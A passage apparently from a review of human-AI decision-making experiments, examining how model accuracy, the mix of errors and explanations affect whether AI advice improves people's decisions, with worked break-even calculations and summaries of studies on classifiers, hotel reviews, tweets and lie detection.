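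The false-alarm-prone AI seemed to help most clearly among medium-skilled players, whose accuracy rose from 70 to 80 percent. Medium-skilled players who had the balanced AI or the one that missed stalls gained about 4 points, which was not significant. But only eight medium-skilled players had the false-alarm-prone AI, and they were already slightly better than the others beforehand. The reported test comparing the three groups pooled accuracy from before and after the advice, so it doesn't show that the groups improved by different amounts.

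Players' skill mattered more than the mix of errors. With AI advice, the weakest 16 players improved from 51 to 67 percent correct. The best nine got 88 percent right both with and without an AI that was much less accurate than they were. If these nine had switched to the AI's answer in a third of disagreements, whether or not it was right, their accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. They may have avoided this loss by recognising bad advice, although nine people are too few to rule out a small drop in accuracy.

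Few players could describe the AI's errors. Even when nine of every ten mistakes were of one kind, most thought the AI made equal numbers of false alarms and missed stalls. They may have rejected false alarms by looking at the vessel again, which doesn't require knowing which errors the AI tends to make. When the AI misses a stall, nothing prompts the user to look again. Five players mentioned paying attention mainly when the AI indicated a stall, and one of them would replay the video to find what the AI had flagged.

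### Errors people can learn to predict

People who know when a model fails can rely on it the rest of the time. *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what makes it easy to learn when a model fails. (The 2025 *Beyond Accuracy* about coloured dots is a different paper.) Online workers played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed along a factory line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each object as defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer.

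Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80 percent likely to be right. If Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects, a worker who accepts every recommendation earns nothing on average. A worker who knows that all the mistakes are on small circles can accept the other 80 recommendations and earn $3.20.

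Each version of the game had 25 workers, who saw the result after every decision. Bansal and colleagues varied the failures in several ways:

- **Simplicity.** Marvin failed under one condition, such as when an object was red and square, or under either of two such conditions. Workers earned more when there was only one.
- **Number of features.** Workers generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.
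- **Consistency.** Marvin failed every time the condition held, or only 85 or 70 percent of the time. In another version, Marvin failed 85 percent of the time when the condition held and 15 percent of the time when it didn't.

When the model made mistakes only under a particular condition, more workers made the best choice as the game went on, though less consistent failures were harder to learn. Workers barely improved when the model could also make mistakes outside that condition, and only about half made the best choice.

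The payments may explain part of this last result. If Marvin never fails outside the condition, accepting its advice there earns 4 cents every time. With a 15 percent failure rate, the average falls to 1 cent, and one mistake cancels the earnings from four successes. Workers therefore had much less to gain from learning the pattern, and frequent losses could have discouraged them from accepting any advice.

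One worker learned Marvin's error pattern gradually. Marvin failed on small circles, but the worker first learned to reject its advice only on small red ones. After losing money on small blue circles, the worker learned to reject its advice on those too, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones. This probably also removed some who had tried to learn the pattern and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

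Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate systems can lead to different team performance, and that a slightly less accurate model can be the better choice if its failures are easier to predict. They also cite their earlier finding that an update can make a model more accurate but hurt team performance if the new model fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

### Errors on easy and difficult cases

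Outside a game, people often have to judge a model by the mistakes they notice, which are more likely to be on easy cases. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences from descriptions of products that someone wanted to buy. Each sentence was labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and people judged whether the label was correct. Ten sentences were easy to label, such as one about pockets and a hood. Ten were difficult, and ten were practically impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

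Three groups of 45 people saw labels that were 73 percent accurate, with eight mistakes all of one kind. Nobody learned the right answers.

| Where the eight mistakes were | Perceived accuracy | Agreement with all labels | Least share of wrong labels that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 64% | 1% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 48% |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 86% | 59% |

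The last column is calculated from the agreement figures. For example, people accepted an average of 6.7 of the ten labels on the impossible sentences. Only two of the ten were right, so people accepted at least 4.7 of the eight wrong ones on average. Some participants said they agreed whenever they were unsure.

The labels that people thought most accurate were therefore the ones that misled them most often. Workers in Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiment made a similar mistake when they trusted a model that shared their errors. Ranking these three sets of labels by perceived accuracy or trust alone would put them in the wrong order of usefulness.

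People may also draw stronger conclusions from a mistake on an easy case, even when they can see every mistake. A person who fails an easy maths question will probably fail harder ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, predict that people reason the same way about AI, so a failure lowers their expectations more when the task is easy for humans. This can mislead them, because an AI may fail at tasks people find easy but succeed at ones they find hard.

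In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generative AI tool's failures make people less willing to use it. They showed 577 US adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

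Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this method, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Chance of success at which that bid breaks even |
|---|---|---|
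| 1 of 10 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid significantly less after seeing more failures, but the drop was small. The tool's observed accuracy fell by 40 points between the first row and the last, while the chance of success implied by the bids fell by only 12. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, so doubts about their own skill could have lowered the bids in every group, as could dislike of risk.

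Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect is possible. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI fell slightly more after failures on easy diagrams, but this result was significant only on a one-sided test.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can cope with an AI that fails in unexpected places as long as the pattern is clear. Both patterns in their experiment were fairly clear, because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of complexity and the failures were all at one end of that order. People in the diagram experiment also saw every failure, whereas people reading ambiguous product descriptions in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues could not tell which labels were wrong. This may explain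 why the two results differ.

### Controlling the mix of errors

An experiment that varies model accuracy should keep the mix of errors similar at each level, or vary it separately. If the more accurate model also has higher recall, a difference in acceptance could come from the accuracy or the recall. The share of positive cases, such as emails that contain a request, should also be the same for each version. The meeting-assistant experiment did not ensure this. The analysis should report people's unaided accuracy separately for positive and negative cases. Someone who recognises 57 percent of stalled vessels and 75 percent of flowing ones has a different break-even accuracy for each, so the same model could improve their decisions on one type and worsen them on the other.

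Experimenters also need to consider whom an error harms. A meeting assistant's mistakes affect its user, but a risk score that wrongly labels a defendant as dangerous harms the defendant, not the person using the score. When errors harm someone other than the user, users' preferences are a poor guide to which errors a model should avoid.

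## Combining accuracy levels with explanations

An explanation gives some account of why a model made a prediction, for example by highlighting the words in a review that most influenced it. Designers usually hope that people will overrule the model when they see that its reasons are bad. But an explanation might make the model more convincing whether or not the model is right. Experimenters can tell these two effects apart by varying the model's accuracy.

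Suppose that people get 65 percent right alone, that the model's errors are independent of theirs, and that they switch in 30 percent of disagreements. A persuasive explanation might raise this to 50 percent for right and wrong advice alike. An explanation that exposes errors might instead lead people to accept 40 percent of right advice and only 20 percent of wrong advice. The switching formula then gives these results:

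| Explanation | Change in accuracy with an 80% model | Change in accuracy with a 60% model | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.5 points | −1.5 points | 65% |
| Persuasive | +7.5 points | −2.5 points | 65% |
| Exposes errors | +8.6 points | +3.2 points | 48% |

With the 80 percent model, both kinds of explanation look like a success. Only the weaker model shows the difference.

Persuasion can even raise the break-even accuracy if people were already slightly selective. Switch rates in the ten datasets described earlier averaged 34 percent for right advice and 20 percent for wrong advice. If an explanation added 20 points to each rate, the break-even accuracy would rise from 52 to 58 percent.

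### A model far better than its users

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other workers had written the fakes. The model was 87 percent accurate on the 320 test reviews. Each group had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews after seeing three training examples.

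Some groups saw explanations without the model's prediction, either ten important words highlighted in the review or the most similar genuine and fake reviews from the training data. Highlighting produced a small but statistically significant increase in workers' accuracy, while the similar reviews had no significant effect. The highlights did not show whether a word suggested a genuine or a fake review, so workers had to infer this from the examples they saw during their own training. One worker noticed that the fake example contained many highlighted uses of "my" and looked for the same pattern in other reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that highlights alone might not have helped without those examples.

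Showing the prediction made a much bigger difference:

| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and words shaded by importance | 72.5% |
| Prediction and the model's stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% |

Adding the shading raised workers' accuracy by more than ten points over showing the prediction alone, but this may be entirely because it persuaded them to agree with the model more often. Workers who saw the shading agreed with the model on 78.7 percent of reviews. The model was 87 percent accurate, so a worker who accepted that share of its predictions at random would get 71.2 percent of reviews right. The workers got 72.5 percent right, so at most about one point of the gain came from recognizing which predictions to accept.

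Lai and Tan also shaded randomly chosen words for another group. This group agreed with the model's prediction 73.4 percent of the time, significantly more often than workers who saw only the prediction. If the workers who saw only the prediction accepted it at random, their accuracy implies that they agreed with it about 66 percent of the time. On that estimate, more than half of the extra agreement came from having any shading, and the rest came from shading the words that mattered.

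Workers in every group that saw predictions accepted correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. The difference was significant in only two of the five groups, those who saw the stated accuracy and those who saw the random shading. It was not significant with the real shading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shading exposed the model's errors.

Even workers who read that the model was about 50 percent accurate did significantly better than those who read no figure, because they followed the model more. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect. In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, a stated accuracy of 60 percent made no difference. Yin and colleagues had told their workers what the percentage counted, which may have had the same effect as the "5 out of 10" wording.

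Because people are near chance on this task, persuading them to agree with the model more often would help even if the model were much weaker. If the same shading had accompanied a 60 percent accurate model and raised agreement by the same amount, people's accuracy would still have risen, from about 53 to 56 percent.

### A model closer to its users

Persuading people to follow the model could help less in the income task. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, workers were 63 percent accurate alone and the model was 75 percent accurate. Zhang and colleagues showed nine workers a bar for each of eight attributes, such as age and occupation. The bar's length and colour showed how strongly the attribute pushed the model towards predicting a high or low income. They compared these workers with nine from the first experiment who had seen only predictions and nine who had also seen confidence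 scores.

The bars were meant to warn people about doubtful predictions, since the bars for the two answers nearly balance when the model is unsure. But workers switched about equally often at every confidence level, just as they did with no explanation. Their final accuracy was slightly lower than without an explanation, though not significantly. They learned the right answer after every case, so a lack of feedback can't explain the result.

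The experiment was far too small to rule out a useful effect, though. If an explanation raised the switch rate from 30 to 50 percent for all advice, it would raise accuracy by 7.2 points on the hotel reviews, where the model was 36 points ahead of people, but by only 2.4 points on the income task, where it was 12 points ahead. Detecting a 2.4-point gain would take about 6,000 decisions in each group, and Zhang and colleagues had 360. Their finding that the bars did not help people tell good predictions from bad ones is more informative than the one about accuracy, but nine people is a small sample for that too.

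In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran a clearer test by using models about as accurate as the people they advised. With such models, persuading people to follow the AI more often neither helps nor harms by itself, so any benefit from an explanation must come from better choices about when to follow it. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered law school admission questions. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis showed that relying on the AI too often did little by itself to lower these participants' performance.

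### Varying both factors

Papenmeier and colleagues' 2019 experiment, unlike any of these, changed the model's accuracy while holding the task fixed. Its 286 participants, about 32 in each of nine groups, sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive. They then sorted the same tweets again with a classifier's help, but were told only that the tweets in the second round were "very similar" to the first.

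The classifiers were 97, 76 and 3 percent accurate. Papenmeier and colleagues made the least accurate one by training the best classifier on reversed labels. Each classifier came with no explanation, with four words highlighted that had driven its decision, or with four random words highlighted. To check that the first kind of highlighting reflected how the classifier decided, they deleted all the other words and ran it again. It gave the same answer for at least 97 percent of tweets, compared with 72 to 77 percent when they kept only the random words.

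The last two columns below give the share of opportunities that people took:

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust (1 to 5) | Changed a wrong answer to the classifier's right one | Changed a right answer to the classifier's wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
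| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. People reported more trust in every version of a better classifier than in any version of a worse one. Explanations never raised reported trust, and they lowered it for the best classifier. For the classifier with 76 percent accuracy, only random highlights lowered it.

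With the best classifier, faithful highlights lowered reported trust but made people significantly more willing to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people follow explanations without much thought while working and judge them more critically when answering a questionnaire. But the best classifier made only about one mistake per person, so 36 percent is around eleven people and 6 percent around two. The researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 follow-up by Papenmeier's group as further evidence that trust and behaviour don't always match.

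Papenmeier and colleagues did not report team accuracy, but the switch rates allow a rough estimate of break-even accuracy. For the 76 percent classifier, the switch rate for wrong advice was 0.33 times the rate for right advice without highlights, 0.44 times with faithful highlights and 0.68 times with random ones. If people got 80 percent right alone, the break-even accuracy would be 57, 64 and 73 percent, respectively. Highlights would also raise it for the other two classifiers, except that random highlights made almost no difference for the worst one. The figures are noisy, but nothing in them suggests that highlights helped people notice the classifiers' errors.

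Random highlights had one apparent benefit. When a person and the 76 percent classifier had made the same mistake, people who saw random highlights corrected it 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for people who saw no highlights. The poor explanation seems to have made them reconsider. But they also abandoned 5 percent of the right answers that the classifier had agreed with, compared with 1 percent without highlights, and there are far more of these answers than shared mistakes. Assuming 80 percent unaided accuracy again, they would abandon about three right answers per 100 tweets and correct about one shared mistake.

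Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. That is probably true of the bad classifier they tested, which was wrong 97 percent of the time about tweets whose meaning was plain, since all the human annotators had agreed on every tweet in the dataset. A 60 percent accurate model on a difficult task is much harder to recognise as bad, and the experiment didn't test anything similar.

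In work first reported in *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr's group varied model accuracy and explanation type over a longer series of decisions. People estimated the jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model that had high or low accuracy and gave either human-like or more abstract explanations. Trust was significantly higher with the accurate model, and self-reported trust in it grew over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations had no general effect on trust but increased it when the model was accurate.

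Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, analysed how much people felt they trusted the advice separately from how much they relied on it. People gave an estimate before and after seeing the advice. Both trust and reliance were higher with the accurate model, and reliance did not decline over the series. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate. A replication gave similar results.

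This result is more encouraging than the tweet experiment's. An explanation that increases reliance on good models without changing reliance on bad ones can help without doing much harm. But everyone saw some explanation, so the result does not show that human-like explanations are better than none. It also does not show that people noticed when the accurate model occasionally gave bad advice. They may have formed an impression of each model from its estimates, then found the human-like explanations convincing only when that impression was good.

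Earlier trust also influenced later reliance, and vice versa. Kahr's thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), adds that the two change differently over time and that first experiences can anchor behaviour. An experiment that measures only one of them, once, at the end, could therefore miss an effect of explanations on the other.

### Explanations that make answers cheap to check

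Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply to these results that most of the explanations tested did not make the answer any easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets someone verify the prediction. For example, anyone can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. But a worker who sees a bar showing that marriage raised an income estimate learns what the model took into account and still has no way to find out what the person earns.

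Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, also in 2023. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so they varied the pay and the difficulty of both the maze and the explanation. Explanations did reduce over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation was easy to follow.

This account implies that the value of checking depends on model accuracy. Under Zhang and colleagues' bonus scheme, catching an error was worth 7 cents, and their workers earned about $8.30 an hour. Suppose that someone who would otherwise accept every prediction can make a check that always catches errors:

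- With a 75 percent accurate model, the check gains 1.75 cents per case on average, which is worth about eight seconds of the worker's time.
- With a 95 percent accurate model, it gains 0.35 cents, worth about a second and a half.

An explanation that cut the time for a check from 20 seconds to five would make checking worthwhile with the first model but not with the second. Quicker checks should therefore reduce over-reliance most when the model is weak, which is also when over-reliance does the most damage. People don't make this calculation while judging profiles, and some check because they care about being right. Still, it would be surprising if people read every explanation carefully at these rates.

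People read explanations quickly. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right on 11 of 15 cases. It either gave no explanation or showed the importance of each fact about the student through highlighting, a bar chart or text. To test attention, the researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who were shown that explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the instruction.

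The hidden instruction was on the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was little reason to read the explanation. People generally spent about 46 percent less time on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. Still, in 45 percent of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. Skimming did not seem to hurt accuracy, which rose from 65.5 percent before advice to 72.3 percent after it. People who took less than two seconds over their final decision did at least as well as those who took longer, though the longer decisions probably included more of the hard cases. The overall gain can't be credited to explanations because it includes people who saw none.

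Compared with no explanation, highlighting roughly doubled the time people spent, bar charts tripled it and text quadrupled it. If people weigh the time an explanation takes against its benefit, a format that takes four times as long has to help them catch many more errors to be worth reading.

### Users who know the field

People may also need some knowledge of the subject to recognise a bad reason. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin reported in 2021 that explanations showing each feature's contribution met more of their criteria for a good explanation when people predicted reoffending than when they predicted the type of forest on a piece of land, a subject most people know little about.

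Hunsicker and colleagues modelled their explanations on Wang and Yin's and tried to make them as effective as possible. Their 218 participants rated six applicants for an insurance and finance clerk job, using each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score. For three applicants, the score matched the average rating from six graduate students in occupational psychology. For the other three, it was biased downwards by 40 percent. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, affected the score.

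The charts for the bad scores were wrong in the same direction as the scores. One showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, but the CV on the same page gave an above-average grade, so anyone who compared the two could see the mistake.

People did notice that something was wrong with the low scores: their own ratings were 27 points away from these on average, compared with 15 points from the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts stayed significantly closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't, while the charts made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores. Participants who saw the charts felt they understood the system better (3.0 against 2.6 on a five-point scale) and did not find the wrong scores any more surprising.

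About 40 percent of participants had experience selecting applicants, and this made no significant difference to the result. That counts against the idea that knowing the field is enough, although "experience" could mean having sat on one interview panel. The harm was modest. Seeing a chart accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores, and the analysis was exploratory. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to help people detect errors, but had noted in their preregistration that explanations might merely convince people.

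Knowledge of the field helps people judge a model's answers only if bad explanations tend to accompany wrong ones. In the tweet experiment, people who read English fluently could presumably see that random highlights made no sense, and they trusted the 76 percent classifier less as a result. But they rejected more of its right answers without rejecting more of its wrong ones, because poor highlighting did not indicate whether a particular tweet was offensive.

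### Explanations by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one, so its explanations may be especially persuasive. Hunsicker and colleagues, whose data date from 2022, give this as a reason to expect more over-reliance now. But a language model can quote and link to its evidence, which makes some answers much easier to check than a bar chart does.

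Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this in fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. A third saw the verdict and percentage restated in words.

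In every group, people most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the model was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. People who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

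That last pattern is only partly good. Although suspicious users do check, users who already trust the model too much are the most likely to settle for its account of the evidence. Warren and colleagues measured trust alongside use, so the result does not show which caused the other.

The ease of opening a document probably mattered a great deal. Warren and colleagues describe earlier work in which language models listed sources as links to outside pages, and people clicked on any of them only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In their own pilot sessions, with the documents in the same window and no time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI altogether. The researchers therefore set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true.

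That change makes the experiment a better test of how people judge an AI, but makes it harder to tell whether the AI helps. Someone who chooses more research hasn't given an answer to score, so there is no team accuracy to compare with unaided accuracy. The pilot also raises the possibility that, if reading the documents is enough to settle a claim, the useful part of the AI may be the search that found them. A break-even experiment would then need a group that gets the documents without a verdict.

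### Testing explanations at several accuracy levels

An experiment on this question needs at least one model that is less accurate than people working alone and one that is more accurate, each tested with and without explanations. Researchers can include a group that sees random explanations, like Lai and Tan's random shading, to measure how much of any effect comes merely from having something extra on the screen.

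The explanations also have to come from the models being tested. If a designer writes sensible explanations for a weak model's wrong answers, people lose whatever warning its real explanations would have given. Writing obviously bad explanations instead makes errors easier to spot than they would be in practice.

Such an experiment must be large. In the example with the 80 and 60 percent models, a persuasive explanation adds three points with the better model and subtracts one point with the worse. Detecting that four-point difference takes about 3,400 decisions in each of the four groups, or 85 people judging 40 cases each, even if every decision is independent. The tweet experiment had about 480 decisions per group. That was enough to detect large changes in trust, but probably too few to detect an explanation that turned a slightly helpful model into a slightly harmful one.

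## Estimating the break-even accuracy from data

An experimenter who has tested people with several models can estimate the break-even accuracy by finding where the gain from advice crosses zero. Suppose that one group gets 65 percent of cases right without a model, and that three other groups judge the same cases with models of differing accuracy:

| Model accuracy | Team accuracy | Change from unaided accuracy |
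|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | −3 points |
| 70% | 67% | +2 points |
| 85% | 73% | +8 points |

The change goes from −3 with the first model to +2 with the second. It crosses zero three-fifths of the way from 55 to 70, so the estimated break-even accuracy is 64 percent. A straight line fitted to all three results gives almost the same answer.

This estimate is much less precise than the accuracy figures used to calculate it. With 2,000 decisions per group, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, but the 95 percent interval for the break-even accuracy runs from 56 to 72 percent, or about 8 points either way. Team accuracy rises by only one point for every three points of model accuracy, so an error of one point in unaided accuracy moves the estimate by three. The unaided group accounts for about two-thirds of the uncertainty. Another 2,000 decisions in that group would narrow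 the interval to about 6 points either way.

Those figures treat every decision as independent, but 2,000 decisions might come from 50 people judging 40 cases each. If people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 7 points, the interval widens to about 10 points either way. The analysis can account for this variation by resampling people instead of individual decisions. It should also resample cases if the result is meant to apply to new cases.

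Comparing each person's first and final answers gives a more precise estimate. If people change about one answer in six, 2,000 decisions with each model give an interval of about 4 points either way.

### Choosing the accuracy levels

Two accuracy levels are too few because a straight line fits any two points, so the data can't show that the line is wrong. Suppose people switch to the model's answer in 40 percent of disagreements when the model is 70 percent accurate and in 30 percent when it is 55 percent accurate, but in only 5 percent when it is 30 percent accurate, because they notice that it is bad. Their accuracy then changes by +2, −3 and −1.75 percentage points, respectively. An experimenter who tested only the best and worst models would estimate the break-even accuracy at 49 percent and conclude that the middle model helps, when it reduces accuracy the most.

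Researchers who test only models that are more accurate than people may have to extrapolate to estimate the break-even accuracy. In the first example, a line through the results for the 70 and 85 percent models crosses zero at 65 percent, but no group in an experiment with only those two models does worse with advice than without it. If people ignore weaker models, the gain may shrink to zero and stay there, leaving no break-even accuracy to find. A useful design has at least one model well below unaided accuracy, one well above it, and one near the expected break-even accuracy.

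Even a good design may fail to distinguish between the two main hypotheses. The interval from 56 to 72 percent includes both the unaided accuracy of 65 percent and the 70 percent that Wickens and Dixon found for older automated aids. Separating them requires a task on which people working alone are right, say, 50 or 90 percent of the time.

### Lie detection with three advisers

People do much worse than that on the task in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, by Haimanti Bhattacharya and colleagues. The researchers asked 545 people in the United States to read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television game show. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as an army captain who climbed mountains. The real one had to answer questions truthfully, and the other two could lie. Participants guessed which contestant was real, so random guesses would be right a third of the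 time.

The AI's guesses came from the language model GPT-4, which had picked the right contestant in 56 percent of 132 transcripts. The researchers drew three sets of five transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Each participant guessed on one set without help, then saw the AI's guesses and chose between their own answer and the AI's for each transcript. Before choosing, some participants learned how many of the five the AI had got right. Participants earned $3 if their final answer on one randomly chosen transcript was correct.

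Each of the six groups had about 90 people and made about 450 decisions:

| AI accuracy | Disclosed? | First guesses right | Switches, as a share of all decisions | Final answers right | Change | Change predicted by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 | −3.3 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 | +0.1 |
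| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 | −0.5 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 | +8.6 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 | +8.3 |

The loss with the undisclosed 20 percent adviser and both gains with the 60 percent adviser are statistically significant. The other three changes are not.

The last column uses the earlier formula s(a − h), with one switch rate for all advice. The switch rate s is the number of switches divided by the number of disagreements. If errors were independent and wrong guesses evenly spread, people would have disagreed with the AI on about two-thirds of transcripts and switched in 33 to 38 percent of those disagreements without disclosure and 21 to 35 percent with it. The predictions are all within 3 points of the results. Advice was clearly harmful only when the AI was less accurate than the participants, made little difference when it was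 about as accurate, and helped when it was more accurate.

Without disclosure, interpolating between the 40 and 60 percent advisers gives a break-even accuracy of about 44 percent, with an interval of roughly 5 points either way if every decision is independent. This is close to the 37 to 40 percent that these groups got right alone and far below 70 percent. The comparison with 70 percent is slightly unfair because that figure comes mostly from tasks where chance is 50 percent. On such a task, 70 percent is two-fifths of the way from chance to perfection, which is equivalent to 60 percent with three options. If that equivalent held here, the 60 percent adviser would have broken even, but it raised accuracy by ten points.

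With disclosure, no group did detectably worse after advice, so the data give no reliable crossing.

### How far to trust the effect of disclosure

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that telling people about the 20 percent adviser's poor record prevented the harm. The change in accuracy from first guess to final answer was significantly better with disclosure than without it. But both groups finished with about 25 percent right. The group that would not learn the AI's accuracy happened to make better first guesses, by almost 5 points, before anyone mentioned an AI, so it had more right answers to lose. Switching fell from 21.5 to 13.6 percent of decisions with disclosure, which is better evidence that disclosure protected people.

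The transcripts also differed in difficulty. Working alone, participants got 28 percent right on the 20 percent adviser's set, 41 percent on the 40 percent adviser's and 37 percent on the 60 percent adviser's. The transcripts that misled the AI apparently misled people too, since 28 percent is significantly worse than guessing. Recording first guesses corrects for differences in overall difficulty, but not for differences in how closely people's errors matched the AI's, which also affect the break-even accuracy. With only five transcripts at each accuracy level, one unusual transcript could change a result noticeably, however many people read it.

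Expectations may explain why disclosure reduced switching for the two weaker advisers but not for the best one. Participants who were told nothing expected the AI to be right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever adviser they had. The best adviser's disclosed score of three therefore matched expectations, while the weaker advisers' scores of one and two fell below them. Participants also switched about 4 percentage points more often for each extra transcript they thought the AI had got right.

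Participants gave their estimate of the AI at the end, so some may have raised it to justify having followed the AI. The researchers checked this with smaller groups, who answered before seeing the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 if they were right. Their expectations were much the same. However, asking early changed how often people switched with the 20 percent adviser, so experimenters should measure expectations in separate groups.

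Participants were also overconfident. On average, they gave their first guesses about a 62 percent chance of being right, but only 35 percent were. Someone who believed their guess had a 62 percent chance should never have switched to an AI with a disclosed accuracy of 20 percent, yet participants did so in about one decision in seven. Because 20 percent is worse than random guessing on a three-way choice, this AI's advice would have been more useful for ruling out an answer, but participants could only keep their own guess or take the AI's.

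### Helping people and beating the AI

Testing whether the pattern holds more widely requires combining many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

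They compared people with AI against two baselines. The first was whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, which is the test of complementarity. The second was people alone, and only this comparison concerns break-even accuracy. In the invented example, people with the 85 percent model get 73 percent right, which is 12 points below the model alone and 8 points above people alone.

The results, in standard deviations (Hedges' g), were:

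| Which was better alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two | People with AI, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| People | +0.46 | +0.46 |

The typical AI in these experiments helped its users, but not enough to match what it could do without them.

When people are better than the AI, the two comparisons are the same because both use people's unaided performance as the baseline. The positive value in the last row shows that AIs that performed worse than their users still helped them on average. If people had switched equally often for right and wrong advice, these AIs should have made their users' decisions worse. So the average break-even accuracy in these experiments was probably below unaided accuracy.

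In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, people did two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI. They classified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI, even though it was less accurate than they were. If errors were independent, this 9-point gain required people to accept at least 65 percent of the correct advice that contradicted them. Even if they accepted all of it, they could have accepted no more than 22 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them.

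Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This seems reasonable for identifying birds in pictures, because people can look at the picture again after seeing a different answer. Some participants also saw descriptions of the AI's accuracy on each type of case, which would have made it easier to judge when to trust it.

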